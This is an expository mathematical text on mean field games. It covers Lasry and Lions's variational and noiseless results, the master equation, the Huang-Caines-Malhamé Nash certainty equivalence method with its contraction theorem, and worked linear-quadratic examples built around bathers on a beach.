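If F and G increase with the density, Φ and Γ are convex. Changing variables from α to the flux w = mα then makes the whole functional convex and the constraint linear, so any solution of the first-order conditions is a minimum. If agents prefer crowded places, Φ is not convex, and an equilibrium may be a stationary point of 𝒥 without minimising it.

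For nonlocal couplings, F has to be the derivative of a functional of the whole distribution. If k is symmetric, the weighted count ∫ k(x − y)m(y) dy is the derivative of ½∬ k(x − y)m(x)m(y) dx dy. But k is asymmetric for pedestrians who mind the people in front of them but not those behind, and then in general no such functional exists.

Non-separable Hamiltonians limit the method more severely. In the summary of his 2010–11 course, which has the same title as the earlier one, Lions considers Hamiltonians H(x, p, m) that depend on the density at the agent's position. He reports that the system follows from a variational principle of this type only if H splits into one part that depends on p and another that depends on m. The congestion model of the previous section, where walking takes more effort in a dense crowd, therefore has no functional of this kind, and one has to work with the two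 equations directly.

### Removing the noise

The first note also treats the deterministic limit, in which ν tends to zero. In the game of the moving bathers, one can follow this limit by hand. With noise ν, the stationary solution has velocity −ax, where a is the positive root of

a² + (3/(2ν)) a − 1 = 0,

and the crowd is Gaussian with variance ν/a.

| ν | a | Variance of positions | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
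| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | −1.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.066 | 1.507 | −1.68 |
| limit ν → 0 | 0 | 1.5 | −1.68 |

Without noise, nobody has to walk back to the café, so the bathers stand still. Their distribution is the equilibrium of the game in which each bather chooses a spot once to minimize x²/2 + (3/2) log m. In this example, the noiseless, long-run case of the mean field game is a static game of the kind Aumann and Schmeidler studied.

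With a deadline, people still move when ν = 0, and the system becomes

−∂ₜu + H(x, Du) = F(x, m), with u(T, x) = G(x, m(T)),

∂ₜm − div( m D_pH(x, Du) ) = 0, with m(0) = m₀.

Neither equation now contains diffusion, so nothing smooths the value function u. For a pedestrian between two equally good exits, u rises from the left exit to the midpoint and falls towards the right one. It has a kink at the midpoint, where its slope jumps and so does the optimal velocity. The HJB equation has no meaning in the ordinary sense at the kink, so one needs a weaker notion of solution, the viscosity solution, which selects the value function from the many functions that satisfy the equation almost everywhere.

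Cardaliaguet and Porretta prove a slightly more general form of Lasry and Lions's theorem for this limit. They assume that m₀ has a bounded density, that F and G produce functions of x with bounded second derivatives, and that H is uniformly convex in p and satisfies some further conditions on how it varies in x. Then, as ν → 0 along a subsequence, u converges uniformly, m converges in a weak sense, and the limits solve the noiseless system.

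The main step is an upper bound on the second derivatives of u that does not depend on ν. The bound allows upward-pointing kinks, like the one between the two exits, where people on either side walk away from each other. It excludes downward-pointing kinks, where people would walk into each other and pile up at one point. The maximum density of the crowd therefore grows at most exponentially in time, at a rate that does not depend on ν.

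If F and G are monotone, the noiseless solution is also unique, but the proof is harder than with noise. A transport equation with a discontinuous velocity can have several solutions, so u does not immediately determine m. Cardaliaguet and Porretta use the fact that the velocity comes from an optimisation problem. Almost every starting point has only one optimal path, and an optimal path never meets a kink in u after its start. Carrying the initial distribution along these paths therefore gives the only possible m.

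All of this relies on couplings that average over the crowd. With a local coupling, F can be as rough as m, so the bound on the second derivatives is no longer available in this form.

### The article of 2007 and the lectures

The longer article grew out of lectures that Lions gave in Kyoto in November 2006. In it, Lasry and Lions use "mean field" for a way of modelling large populations that is broader than the game. They present three models from economics and finance, and only the first is a mean field game in the sense used so far, the limit of N-player Nash equilibria from the two notes. The second describes how a price forms. Buyers and sellers of a good each have a price in mind, which fluctuates randomly, and they trade where the two groups meet. After a trade, the buyer becomes a seller at a slightly higher price and the seller becomes a buyer at a slightly lower one, because of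 transaction costs. The unknowns are the densities of the two groups and the moving price that separates them. The model has no HJB equation because the traders follow a fixed rule. The third model concerns the effect of trading on the volatility of asset prices.

The derivation did not yet cover players who observe everyone. The number of variables in their value functions grows with N, so it is unclear in which space a limit should exist. Lions worked on this problem in his courses at the Collège de France, where he taught mean field games from October 2006. Cardaliaguet and Porretta trace much of the later literature to the courses of 2007 to 2012. They cite one of his uniqueness conditions by its lecture dates, 5 and 12 November 2010, and their notes include a guide to which topics he covered when.

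In 2007–08, Lions used the players' symmetry to identify a space on which the limit as N grows could be defined. He considered functions that depend on the N positions only through their empirical distribution. He showed that if a sequence of these functions is bounded, and a common bound limits how much they change as the distribution changes, then a subsequence converges to a function U(m) on the space of probability distributions.

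To write differential equations for U, he also needed its derivative in m. He replaced the distribution m with a random variable X with that distribution, and differentiated with respect to X. For example, if U(m) = m̄²/2, where m̄ is the mean position, then U in terms of X is (E[X])²/2, and its gradient is m̄ for every agent. With N players, m̄ is their average position, and the derivative of the same function in one player's position is m̄/N, which is the gradient multiplied by that player's 1/N share of the population.

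A year later Lions applied this calculus to the equations for N-player Nash equilibria. As N → ∞, he obtained a single equation, the master equation, for a function U(t, x, m), the lowest remaining cost at time t for an agent at x when the population has distribution m. Given U, one can solve the mean field game system for any initial distribution m₀ by solving the Fokker-Planck equation with drift −D_pH(x, D_xU(t, x, m), m) from m₀ to get m(t), then setting u(t, x) = U(t, x, m(t)). The master equation therefore covers all initial distributions at once, but one of its variables is a whole distribution. By the 2010–11 course, Lions was using it for noise that affects all players together.

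## The Huang-Caines-Malhamé formulation

Huang, Caines and Malhamé arrived at the same kind of equilibrium through wireless engineering, where they were looking for control rules that each phone in a large network could follow using only its own measurements. They published their first results about three years before Lasry and Lions's notes.

### Phones that share a frequency band

In code division multiple access (CDMA), a common technique in mobile networks of the early 2000s, all phones transmit on the same band, so each phone's signal interferes with the others'. When one phone raises its power, its own connection improves and the others get worse, until the other phones raise their power too. Huang, Caines and Malhamé had treated this mainly as a problem for one central controller in *Stochastic Power Control for Wireless Systems*. A year later, in *Individual and Mass Behaviour in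 Large Population Stochastic Wireless Power Control Problems* (2003), they asked what changes when the number of phones is large.

In their model, the state of phone i has two components. The attenuation ξᵢ is the logarithm of the factor by which the signal weakens on its way to the base station, and it fluctuates randomly around a long-run level. The other component is the transmitted power pᵢ, which the phone changes at a rate αᵢ. The base station therefore receives the power e^(ξᵢ)pᵢ. For a good connection, this should stay near a fixed multiple γ of the interference, so the phone's cost per unit of time is

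( e^(ξᵢ)pᵢ − γ[ (1/N) Σ_{k≠i} e^(ξₖ)pₖ + η ] )² + r αᵢ²,

where η is background noise and r penalises abrupt changes of power.

If one controller minimises the sum of these costs, the best rate for each phone depends on its own power and on a weighted sum of all the other powers, with weights that depend on every phone's attenuation. Huang and colleagues considered this rule unrealistic for a large network. But they noted that the weighted sum has many small terms, so its random fluctuations should be small, and a phone could replace it with a known function of time.

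They worked out this idea for a simpler game in which the attenuation is constant. Agent i has a single state with linear dynamics, dXᵢ = (aXᵢ + gαᵢ)dt + √(2ν)dBᵢ, and a quadratic cost for its distance from the target γ(average of the others + η). They replaced the target with a deterministic function z*(t). Each agent then has an ordinary tracking problem, and its optimal control depends only on its own state and on a function of time that it can compute in advance. When every agent tracks z*, the population has average X̄(t), and z* is the right function only if it equals γ(X̄ + η).

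The parameters of their example include γ = 0.6 and η = 0.25. If the agents expect the target to settle at c, their average state settles at 0.952c, slightly lower because control is penalised. The actual target then settles at 0.6 × (0.952c + 0.25) = 0.571c + 0.15. Starting from a guess of 0 and using each result as the next guess gives 0.15, 0.236, 0.285 and eventually 0.35, where the expected and actual targets agree. Each round multiplies the error by 0.571.

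The result was weaker for the phones themselves. The theorem assumes that a consistent solution exists and concludes that the resulting controls are nearly an equilibrium when N is large. Caines (2012) still used the phone problem as the motivating example in *ε-Nash Mean Field Games*.

### Agents with different dynamics

Real phones, firms and pedestrians are not identical. In 2004, Huang, Caines and Malhamé's *Large-population cost-coupled LQG problems* extended the method to linear agents that had different dynamics and affected each other only through their costs. (LQG stands for linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise.) A year later, their *Nash Strategies and Adaptation for Decentralized Games Involving Weakly-coupled Agents* allowed the population to affect the agents' dynamics as well.

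*Large-Population Cost-Coupled LQG Problems With Nonuniform Agents* (Huang, Caines and Malhamé, 2007; submitted in 2005) gives the fullest account of the linear case. It allows the coefficient a in the dynamics to differ from agent to agent. Each agent knows its own coefficient but only the statistical distribution of the others' coefficients. This is enough to compute z*, so the agents do not have to exchange messages. Under a contraction condition, repeated best responses lead to the equilibrium from any bounded initial guess of z*, as in the example above. The agents can compute this iteration before the game starts.

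### The 2006 model

In *Large Population Stochastic Dynamic Games*, Huang and colleagues dropped the assumption that dynamics are linear and costs quadratic. The model has N agents, each with a single real number as its state, and the agents belong to K classes. For an agent i of class k,

dXᵢ = (1/N) Σⱼ bₖ(Xᵢ, αᵢ, Xⱼ) dt + √(2ν) dBᵢ,

Jᵢ = E ∫₀ᵀ (1/N) Σⱼ L(Xᵢ, αᵢ, Xⱼ) dt.

Every other agent contributes a share 1/N to agent i's drift and cost. The classes may differ in their drift functions and initial distributions, but L and the noise are the same for everyone. In a long station corridor, for example, the classes could be commuters, with drift α, and travellers with heavy luggage, with drift α/2.

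The functions bₖ and L can be nonlinear in all their arguments. For example, let L(x, α, y) = (1 + w(x − y))α²/2, where w is a smooth bump function that is positive only when y is close to x. Averaging L over y gives (1 + crowding near x)α²/2, a smoothed version of the congestion cost from the section on mean field equilibrium, so the model includes games with non-separable Hamiltonians. The phones' cost contains the square of an average, so it is not an average of some L over y, but Huang and colleagues remark that their analysis adapts to costs that are functions of such averages.

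As N grows, the share of class k has to approach a fixed number πₖ (they call this assumption H0). The sums then turn into integrals over K distributions m¹(t), …, m^K(t), one for each class:

bₖ(x, α, m) = Σ_l π_l ∫ bₖ(x, α, y) m^l(t, dy),

and likewise for L. A measure flow now consists of K flows, and there are K value functions, one for each class. The K HJB equations do not contain each other's unknowns. Once the flow is fixed, one can solve them separately.

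### Two maps and a fixed point

The best-response map takes a measure flow m, solves the K HJB equations, and gives K feedback controls φ₁(t, x), …, φ_K(t, x).

A second map goes from controls back to flows. Given any K feedback controls, suppose all agents use the control of their class. Their states then follow K McKean-Vlasov equations,

dXₖ = bₖ(Xₖ, φₖ(t, Xₖ), m(t)) dt + √(2ν) dBₖ, where m^k(t) is the distribution of Xₖ(t),

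and the map gives the distributions of the solution. This differs slightly from the loop in the section on mean field equilibrium, which left the expected flow in the drift while computing the new one. Here the drift already contains the population that actually forms, and only the controls still reflect the old expectation. The equilibria are the same, since at an equilibrium the two flows coincide.

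As before, an equilibrium is a flow that is unchanged after both maps are applied in turn. Huang and colleagues call the search for such a flow the Nash certainty equivalence (NCE) methodology. The NCE principle is the property that such a flow exists. "Certainty equivalence" is an older term in control theory for optimising as if an uncertain quantity had a known, fixed value. In the game, that quantity is the behaviour of the other agents.

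### The six assumptions

A function is Lipschitz if its value changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its argument. The assumptions on the limiting game are as follows.

| Assumption | Content | Role in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | Controls come from a closed, bounded interval. | HJB equation |
| H2 | Drift and cost are bounded, continuous, and Lipschitz in the agent's own state and in the other agent's state. | HJB and McKean-Vlasov equations |
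| H3 | First and second derivatives of drift and cost in the agent's own state are bounded and uniformly continuous, and Lipschitz in the other agent's state. | Smooth value functions |
| H4 | The drift is Lipschitz in the control. | McKean-Vlasov equation |
| H5 | For any population and any slope of the value function, exactly one control is optimal, and it is Lipschitz in the state and the slope. | A single best response |
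| H6 | The optimal feedback control is continuous, and Lipschitz in the state. | McKean-Vlasov equation |

H1 to H4 ensure that each HJB equation has exactly one bounded smooth solution, provided the flow does not change too abruptly in time. H5 then ensures that there is only one minimising control at each point. When the drift is linear in α and the cost contains α² with a positive factor, finding this control means minimising a parabola over an interval.

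Unlike the other assumptions, which restrict the control problem's data, H6 restricts its solution. Huang and colleagues note that checking it usually requires more specific assumptions, such as a drift that is linear in the control and a smooth, convex cost. Given H6, the McKean-Vlasov equations have exactly one solution for each set of controls. Over a short time s, the resulting flow changes by at most a constant multiple of √s, since Brownian motion moves an agent a distance of order √s. The new flow is therefore regular enough to put back into the HJB equations, so one can repeat the loop indefinitely.

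### The composite gain theorem

Proving that the loop converges requires a measure of the distance between two populations. A flow contains too little information for this, because it records only how many agents are in each place at each time. On a circular track, for instance, a uniform crowd has the same flow whether everyone stands still or everyone walks at the same speed. Huang and colleagues therefore compare probability distributions P and P̃ of whole paths. They pair the paths of P with those of P̃, take the largest gap between the two paths in each pair over the interval from 0 to T, and count every gap above 1 as 1. The distance D(P, P̃) is the smallest average gap that any pairing can achieve.

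The proof combines two estimates:

- Responding: if the agents expect P̃ instead of P, their feedback controls change by at most c₁ D(P, P̃), at every time, at every state and in every class.
- Generating: if the feedback controls change by at most δ, the resulting distribution of paths changes by at most c₂δ.

Going once around the loop multiplies the distance between two populations by at most c₁c₂. The theorem is that, under H1 to H6 and the composite gain condition c₁c₂ < 1, the game has exactly one solution. This follows from the contraction principle, by which a map that shrinks all distances by a fixed factor has exactly one fixed point, and applying the map repeatedly leads to that point from anywhere. Since no distance exceeds 1, k rounds bring any initial guess to within (c₁c₂)ᵏ of the equilibrium. For c₁c₂ = 0.5, ten rounds bring it within 0.001.

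Huang and colleagues prove the second estimate. Take two sets of controls that differ by at most δ, and let an agent under the old controls and an agent under the new ones have the same starting point and the same noise. Let h(t) be the expected largest gap between their paths up to time t, again with gaps above 1 counted as 1. The gap grows for three reasons. The two agents are already in different places, which contributes at most C₁h per unit of time. They use different controls, which contributes at most C₂δ. The populations around them also differ, which contributes at most C₃h, because the distance between the populations cannot exceed the average gap for this particular pairing. Adding these up gives

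h(t) ≤ ∫₀ᵗ [ (C₁ + C₃) h(s) + C₂δ ] ds,

and Gronwall's lemma, the standard tool for inequalities of this form, gives

h(T) ≤ c₂δ, with c₂ = C₂ (e^((C₁+C₃)T) − 1) / (C₁ + C₃).

C₁ depends on how steeply the feedback controls vary with the state, so one value of c₂ works for all flows only if these slopes have a common bound. c₂ also grows exponentially with the horizon T. If C₁, C₂ and C₃ all equal 1, c₂ is 0.25 for T = 0.2, 3.2 for T = 1 and 27 for T = 2. At T = 2, c₁ would have to be below 0.04 for the theorem to apply.

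### The estimate that the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes the first estimate, which Huang and colleagues call feedback regularity. H1 to H6 do not imply that the constant c₁ exists, let alone that it is small. Finding c₁ for a given game requires bounding how much the slope of the value function changes when the flow changes, uniformly over all times and states.

Huang and colleagues do this for one class of agents with

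dXᵢ = (aXᵢ + gαᵢ + κ·avg φ(Xⱼ)) dt + √(2ν) dBᵢ

and running cost (Xᵢ − γ·avg ψ(Xⱼ))² + rαᵢ², where avg is the average over all agents j, and φ and ψ are bounded Lipschitz functions. The population enters nonlinearly, through φ and ψ, but for a fixed flow each agent still has a linear-quadratic problem. Its optimal control is −(g/r)(Π(t)x + s(t)), and the equation for Π does not contain the flow. A change in the flow therefore moves the control up or down by the same amount at every x. To bound c₁, one only has to bound the change in s(t), which is at most a constant times |κ| plus another constant times |γ|. If both couplings are weak enough, c₁ is as small as one likes.

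They add that explicit estimates are "much more difficult" for general nonlinear models. In those models, the flow can change the control by different amounts at different states, and the bound has to come from a nonlinear partial differential equation. Their illustration does not satisfy the theorem's assumptions, because its unbounded controls violate H1 and its unbounded drift and cost violate H2. The earlier linear-quadratic games violate the assumptions in the same way. The theorem also does not apply to the phones, which have a two-dimensional state and no noise in the power component. In *Nash Certainty Equivalence in Large Population Stochastic Dynamic Games*, Huang and colleagues gave a complete contraction proof for a game much like the illustration, but with no deadline. The proof's condition again requires the agents to be insensitive enough to the population.

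In the beach game, whether the loop converges depends on the strength of the coupling. This game also violates H1 and H2, but one can compute the effect of one round of the loop directly. In the original version, with a crowding cost of (3/2) log m and an equilibrium variance of 2, an expected variance of 2.01 leads to a resulting variance of about 1.985 over a long afternoon. The loop therefore multiplies small errors by −1.5 and moves away from the equilibrium. With a crowding cost of ½ log m, the factor is −0.32 and the loop converges quickly. The loop converges only if the weight on log m is below about 1.15. Both versions have an equilibrium, so one can exist even when the composite gain condition fails.

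### The two founding programmes

In *A Locality Generalization of the NCE (Mean Field) Principle* (2008), Huang, Caines and Malhamé described Lasry and Lions's approach as closely related to their own. The name "mean field game" comes from Lasry and Lions and has largely displaced "Nash certainty equivalence" (NCE).

| | Huang, Caines and Malhamé | Lasry and Lions |
|---|---|---|
| First papers | 2003 (linear-quadratic), 2006 (nonlinear) | 2006 (two notes), 2007 (article) |
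| Agents | several classes with different dynamics | identical in the limit |
| Effect of the population | on costs and dynamics | on costs |
| State space of the nonlinear model | the real line | a periodic box of any dimension |
| Order of the argument | limit first, then finite games | finite games first, then limit |
| Condition for uniqueness | composite gain below 1 | monotone coupling |

Huang (2018), in *Mean Field Games*, calls his group's approach top-down and Lasry and Lions's bottom-up. In the top-down approach, one postulates a deterministic flow, imposes consistency, and then checks how well the resulting controls work for N agents. In the 2006 paper, these controls form an ε-Nash equilibrium for large N. The bottom-up approach starts from the N-player equations, as in Lasry and Lions's first note.

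Huang and colleagues explain in their 2007 paper why the top-down route handles differences between agents better. If all agents are alike, the large matrices that describe a linear-quadratic Nash equilibrium have only a few distinct entries, however large N is, so one can follow each entry to its limit. If the number of different agents grows with N, the number of distinct entries grows combinatorially. On the top-down route, a diverse population only adds an average over types to the consistency condition. The 2008 paper let each agent weight the others differently, for instance by distance, as when a shop competes mainly with its neighbours. The method still works, but each agent then tracks its own population average.

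The drawback of the top-down route, according to Liang, Wang and Zhang (2025) in *Open-Loop and Closed-Loop Strategies for Linear Quadratic Mean Field Games*, is that it usually yields only conservative sufficient conditions for a solution. The bottom-up route can yield conditions that are both necessary and sufficient, but it requires heavier calculations. Huang and Zhou (2019), in *Linear Quadratic Mean Field Games*, related the two routes for linear-quadratic games with identical agents and a finite time horizon. They call a game asymptotically solvable if the equations for the N-player equilibrium have solutions for all large N, with a bound that does not depend on N. The contraction condition of the 2007 paper implies asymptotic solvability, which in turn implies that the fixed-point problem has exactly one solution. The second implication does not hold in reverse, and in some games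 the fixed-point problem has a solution even though the games are not asymptotically solvable. A solution of the limiting equations alone therefore does not guarantee well-behaved equilibria of this type in the finite games.

Contraction rules out multiple equilibria by limiting how strongly agents react to the population, whether they seek company or avoid it, while monotonicity does so by restricting the direction of the reaction, whatever its strength. The moving bathers dislike crowds, so their game is monotone for every positive weight on the crowding cost, including weights for which the loop diverges. In the linear-quadratic game from 2003, agents raise their own state when the average rises, which violates monotonicity, but with γ = 0.6 each round of the loop shrinks errors to 57 per cent of their previous size, so the equilibrium is unique. Lasry and Lions's uniqueness theorem therefore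 does not cover the model that Huang, Caines and Malhamé started from.

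## The linear-quadratic case, solved by hand

When the dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic, the two partial differential equations of a mean field game reduce to a few ordinary ones, and in the simplest cases these have solutions in closed form. Take the beach with the café at 0 again, and let the bathers walk until a closing time T. Each has dynamics dX = α dt + √(2ν) dB and cost

E[ ∫₀ᵀ ½α² dt + ½q(X_T − β m̄_T)² ],

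where m̄_T is the average position of the crowd at time T and q is the weight on ending up in the right place. The number β determines where that place is. For β = 0 every bather wants to finish at the café, for β = 1 at the centre of the crowd, and for β = 0.5 halfway between the two. For β = 2 everyone wants to be twice as far from the café as the average bather, and for negative β on the other side of the café from the crowd.

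### The best response to a fixed target

A bather who takes the crowd as given treats c = β m̄_T as a fixed number. Her Hamiltonian is p²/2, so the HJB equation is

−∂ₜu − ν∂ₓₓu + ½(∂ₓu)² = 0, with u(T, x) = ½q(x − c)².

The terminal cost is quadratic in x, which suggests trying u(t, x) = ½P(t)(x − c)² + w(t). Inserting this gives

−½(P′ − P²)(x − c)² − (w′ + νP) = 0.

This holds for every x only if both brackets are zero:

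P′ = P², with P(T) = q, and w′ = −νP, with w(T) = 0.

The equation for P is a Riccati equation, an ordinary differential equation whose right-hand side is quadratic in the unknown. To solve it, note that 1/P has derivative −1, so 1/P(t) = 1/q + T − t. Therefore

P(t) = q/(1 + q(T − t)) and w(t) = ν log(1 + q(T − t)).

The best velocity is −∂ₓu = −P(t)(x − c). The bather walks toward her target, and at a given distance from it she walks faster as closing time approaches, because P increases. Noise adds w to her expected cost but does not change the formula for her best velocity.

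### Making the target consistent

If everyone walks this way, the average position satisfies m̄′ = −P(m̄ − c). The solution is

m̄(t) = c + (m̄₀ − c)(1 + q(T − t))/(1 + qT),

so the average moves toward c at constant speed and ends at (m̄₀ + qTc)/(1 + qT). In equilibrium c must equal β m̄_T, which gives

m̄_T = m̄₀/(1 + (1 − β)qT).

From here on, let q = T = m̄₀ = 1. The crowd's average then moves half the distance from 1 to the target c, and m̄_T = 1/(2 − β). For β = 0.5, the target is 1/3 and the final average is 2/3, which is halfway from 1 to 1/3.

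| β | Target c | Final average m̄_T | Repeated best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | diverges, alternating |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | arrives in one round |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 | converges |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | converges |
| 1.5 | 3 | 2 | converges |
| 2 | none | none | grows by 1 each round |
| 3 | −3 | −1 | diverges |

At β = 2 there is no equilibrium. If the bathers expect the target to be c, their average ends at (1 + c)/2, so the actual target is 1 + c, always one unit beyond the one they expected. If their average starts at 0 instead, it ends at c/2 and the actual target is c, so every c gives an equilibrium.

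For other values of q and T, the critical value is β = 1 + 1/(qT). A game with an equilibrium over a short afternoon may therefore have none over a longer one. With β = 1.5 and q = 1, the final average is 2 for T = 1 and 20 for T = 1.9. No equilibrium exists for T = 2, and for T = 3 the final average is −2.

A planner who controls all the bathers does not have this problem. *Linear-Quadratic Mean Field Games* (Bensoussan, Sung and colleagues, 2014) shows that the planner's version of such a game always has exactly one solution. In the bathers' game, the planner would bring the average to 1/(1 + (1 − β)²), which is 0.5 for β = 2 and 0.8 for β = 0.5. For β = 0.5, moving the average there costs 0.100 per bather, compared with 0.111 at the equilibrium. Both figures leave out the cost of the spread around the average, which is the same for each.

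### Repeating the best response

Each round of the loop replaces an expected target c with β(1 + c)/2. This multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by β/2, so the loop converges only if |β| is below 2.

For β = −3, a first guess of 0 leads to −1.5, then 0.75, −2.63, 2.44 and −5.16. The guesses alternate between the two sides of the equilibrium at −0.6 and land further from it each time. In their 2007 paper, Huang and colleagues describe a market with this kind of negative feedback, where the price falls as the firms' average output rises and each firm wants an output proportional to the price. If firms expect low output from the others, they all expand, and the price then falls more than they expected. A strong enough reaction produces the same swings as β = −3.

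Averaging each guess with the response to it repairs this. The next guess is then

½c + ½·(−1.5)(1 + c) = −0.75 − 0.25c.

If the first guess is 0, the next four are −0.75, −0.563, −0.609 and −0.598, and each round shrinks the error to a quarter of its size. A running average of all past responses, as in fictitious play, also converges.

Averaging cannot make the loop converge when each full step enlarges the error without changing its sign. For β = 3, a full step multiplies the error by 1.5 and a half step multiplies it by 1.25, so smaller steps only slow the divergence.

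The equilibrium at β = 3 is strange in another way. The average bather starts at 1, heads for −3 and reaches −1, passing the café at t = ½. With half the time left, the critical value of β is 1 + 1/0.5 = 3, so the game played from then on has an equilibrium only if the average position at t = ½ is exactly 0, the café's position. In a finite crowd, random movement would almost certainly put the average slightly to one side.

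The criterion of Huang and Zhou for asymptotic solvability confirms the suspicion. For this game, it requires the Riccati equation

S′ = S², with S(T) = q(1 − β),

to have a solution on the whole interval from 0 to T. For β = 3 the solution goes to minus infinity as t falls to ½. The criterion holds only for β < 2, although the fixed-point problem has exactly one solution for every β except 2. Their contraction condition works out to |β| < 2, the same range in which the loop converges.

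### Why the equations close

The value function in this game is always a parabola, so P, w and c determine it. The best velocity is therefore linear in x, and a bather's position at any time is a linear combination of her starting position and the noise, plus a constant. If the crowd starts out Gaussian, it stays Gaussian, and its mean and variance describe it completely. The variance V satisfies

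V′ = −2PV + 2ν,

which gives V₀/4 + ν at closing time, whatever β is.

Finding the equilibrium requires only P and the mean, since nothing else about the distribution enters the calculation of c. The average of a linear function depends only on the average of its argument, so the equation for m̄ does not contain the variance or any other feature of the distribution. It holds for any starting distribution with finite variance.

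The linear-quadratic case reduces computation even more in higher dimensions. For an agent with ten state variables, a grid with ten points per axis has 10¹⁰ nodes, while P is a symmetric 10 × 10 matrix with 55 distinct entries. A computer can solve the Riccati equation for P almost instantly.

### Other linear-quadratic games

The 2007 model of Huang, Caines and Malhamé has the drift aX + gα, the target z* = γ(m̄ + η) and the control cost rα² familiar from the previous section. There is no deadline, and agents discount future costs at a rate ρ, so the Riccati equation becomes an ordinary quadratic equation for a constant Π,

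ρΠ = 2aΠ − (g²/r)Π² + 1.

Each type of agent, that is, each value of a, has its own Π. The types affect each other only through z*, and one round of best responses shrinks errors in z* at least by the factor

average over a of γ(g²/r) / [ (a − ρ/2)² + g²/r − ρ²/4 ],

provided this is below 1 and each type's controlled dynamics are stable. In the 2004 version of the paper, Huang and colleagues use the values a = g = 1, r = 0.1, ρ = 0.5 and γ = 0.6. The factor is then 0.571, as in the game with a constant target from the previous section. If half the agents had a = 3 instead, it would drop to 0.457. The states of these agents run away from 0 faster, which makes control more expensive, so they follow the target less closely.

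For identical agents, the 2004 paper also gives the path of the average in closed form. With η = 0.25 and an initial average of 0, the average approaches 1/3 exponentially at a rate of about 1.89. An individual agent corrects random deviations from its expected path faster, at a rate of 3.

Huang and colleagues also consider an agent who has slightly wrong statistics about the population while everyone else has the right ones. In the beach game, if such an agent misjudges c by δ, her expected cost rises by only δ²/4, or 0.0025 for an error of 0.1.

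Bardi (2012), in *Explicit Solutions of Some Linear-Quadratic Mean Field Games*, solves games in which agents minimise their long-run average cost. Like Lasry and Lions in their first note, he starts from N players, but he has explicit formulas for every N. In the limit, for agents with no drift of their own, the part of the running cost that matters for their choices is

½Rα² + q(x − h)² + κ(x − h)(m̄ − r),

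where R is now the weight on effort. The agent prefers position h, and κ is the cost of being displaced from h in the same direction as the crowd is from a reference position r. The population settles into a Gaussian distribution with mean (2qh + κr)/(2q + κ) and variance ν√(R/(2q)). Bardi proves that this is the only solution if κ ≥ 0. For negative κ other than −2q, he shows that it is the only one with a quadratic value function and a Gaussian population.

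At κ = −2q the position cost equals q(x − m̄ − (h − r))², apart from a term the agent cannot influence, so each agent wants to be offset from the average by h − r. If h and r differ, every agent wants to be on the same side of the average, and no Gaussian solution exists. If h = r, every agent wants to be at the average, and any value of the average gives a solution. The beach game has the same two outcomes at its critical value of β, which approaches 1 as T grows.

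Bensoussan and colleagues treat games with a deadline in any dimension, with coefficients that may vary over time. An equilibrium exists if and only if a linear system of ordinary differential equations has a solution, with conditions at both ends of the time interval. For the beach game, the unknowns are the average position ξ and the average slope s of the value function:

ξ′ = −s, s′ = 0, with ξ(0) = m̄₀ and s(T) = q(1 − β)ξ(T).

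In one dimension, they prove that there is exactly one equilibrium under a convexity condition, which here means β ≤ 1. The condition is not necessary, since there is also exactly one equilibrium when β is between 1 and 2.

In two dimensions, convex costs do not guarantee an equilibrium. Bensoussan and colleagues give an example in which an agent's drift depends on its position relative to the average, and the costs of position and effort are convex quadratics. At one horizon between 0.83 and 0.86, no equilibrium exists for some starting averages.

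### Adding nonlinear terms

Some nonlinear terms leave the closure intact. Suppose the bathers' target is 3 tanh(m̄_T), which is close to 3m̄_T near the café and levels off at ±3 away from it. For a fixed target, each bather's problem is the same as before, so the crowd's average still moves halfway to the target. If the average starts at 0, the equilibrium condition is one equation in one unknown, m̄_T = 1.5 tanh(m̄_T). Its solutions are 0 and about ±1.29, so the game now has three equilibria.

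Cecchin and Dianetti (2026), in *Convergence for Linear Quadratic Potential Mean Field Games*, study games with such targets in both the running and the terminal cost. They show that when players choose their controls as functions of the noise, the average positions in N-player equilibria can converge only to paths that minimise the cost in a control problem for the average alone. Some mean field equilibria are therefore not limits of these N-player equilibria.

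A nonlinear drift is more serious. Put the bathers in the water, where a current adds −X³ to their velocity, and go back to the target c = β m̄_T. The HJB equation becomes

−∂ₜu − ν∂ₓₓu + ½(∂ₓu)² + x³ ∂ₓu = 0.

If u is the parabola from before, the new term equals P(x⁴ − cx³), and nothing else in the equation can cancel x⁴. Adding a multiple of x⁴ to u creates terms in x⁶, and no polynomial of higher degree works either. Finding the value function now requires solving a partial differential equation, and the best velocity is no longer linear in x.

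The equation for the average fails separately. Even if the bathers kept to a linear control, it would be

m̄′ = −P(m̄ − c) − E[X³],

and the average does not determine E[X³]. If everyone is at 1, the current moves the average at velocity −1. If half the bathers are at 0 and half at 2, the average is also 1, but the current moves it at −4. The equation for E[X³] contains E[X⁵], which in turn depends on E[X⁷], so the list of equations never ends. Assuming a Gaussian crowd would cut it short, since E[X³] would then be m̄³ + 3m̄V. But the current pulls distant bathers in disproportionately fast, so the crowd does not stay Gaussian.

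The crowd still enters each bather's cost only through the number m̄_T, so the equilibrium condition is still one equation for c. But checking each guess now requires solving an HJB equation and then a Fokker-Planck equation. In the 2006 model of Huang and colleagues, a guess must specify the whole measure flow rather than a single number.

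## When an equilibrium exists and when it is unique

Most games outside the linear-quadratic class have no known formula for the equilibrium. One can still prove that an equilibrium exists under fairly mild assumptions, but proving uniqueness requires much stronger ones.

### Existence by a fixed-point theorem

Cardaliaguet and Porretta prove existence for games on a periodic domain with ν > 0 and couplings that smooth the distribution. The Hamiltonian H(x, p, m) may be non-separable, but it must be smooth enough and satisfy D_xH·p ≥ −C(1 + |p|²). The slope of the terminal cost in x must have the same bound for every distribution. The proof uses the map from an expected flow μ to the resulting flow m.

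1. Choose the candidate flows. Measure the distance between two distributions by the average distance people have to walk to turn one into the other, if they do so as efficiently as possible. The candidates are all flows that move at most C₁√s in any time s. This set is convex, since a mixture of two such flows is another one. It is also compact: every sequence of candidates has a subsequence that converges to a candidate.
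2. Solve the HJB equation for an expected flow μ. The growth condition on H implies that |Du|² grows at most exponentially as one goes back from the deadline. The slope of u therefore has a bound K that is the same for every μ.
3. Solve the Fokker-Planck equation. Since the slope of u is bounded, so is the agents' speed. As in the 2006 model of Huang and colleagues, the new flow m therefore moves at most a constant times √s in a short time s. If C₁ is at least this constant, m is also a candidate.
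4. Check continuity. If the expected flows μₙ converge to μ, then the costs converge, and so do the value functions, their slopes and the resulting flows.

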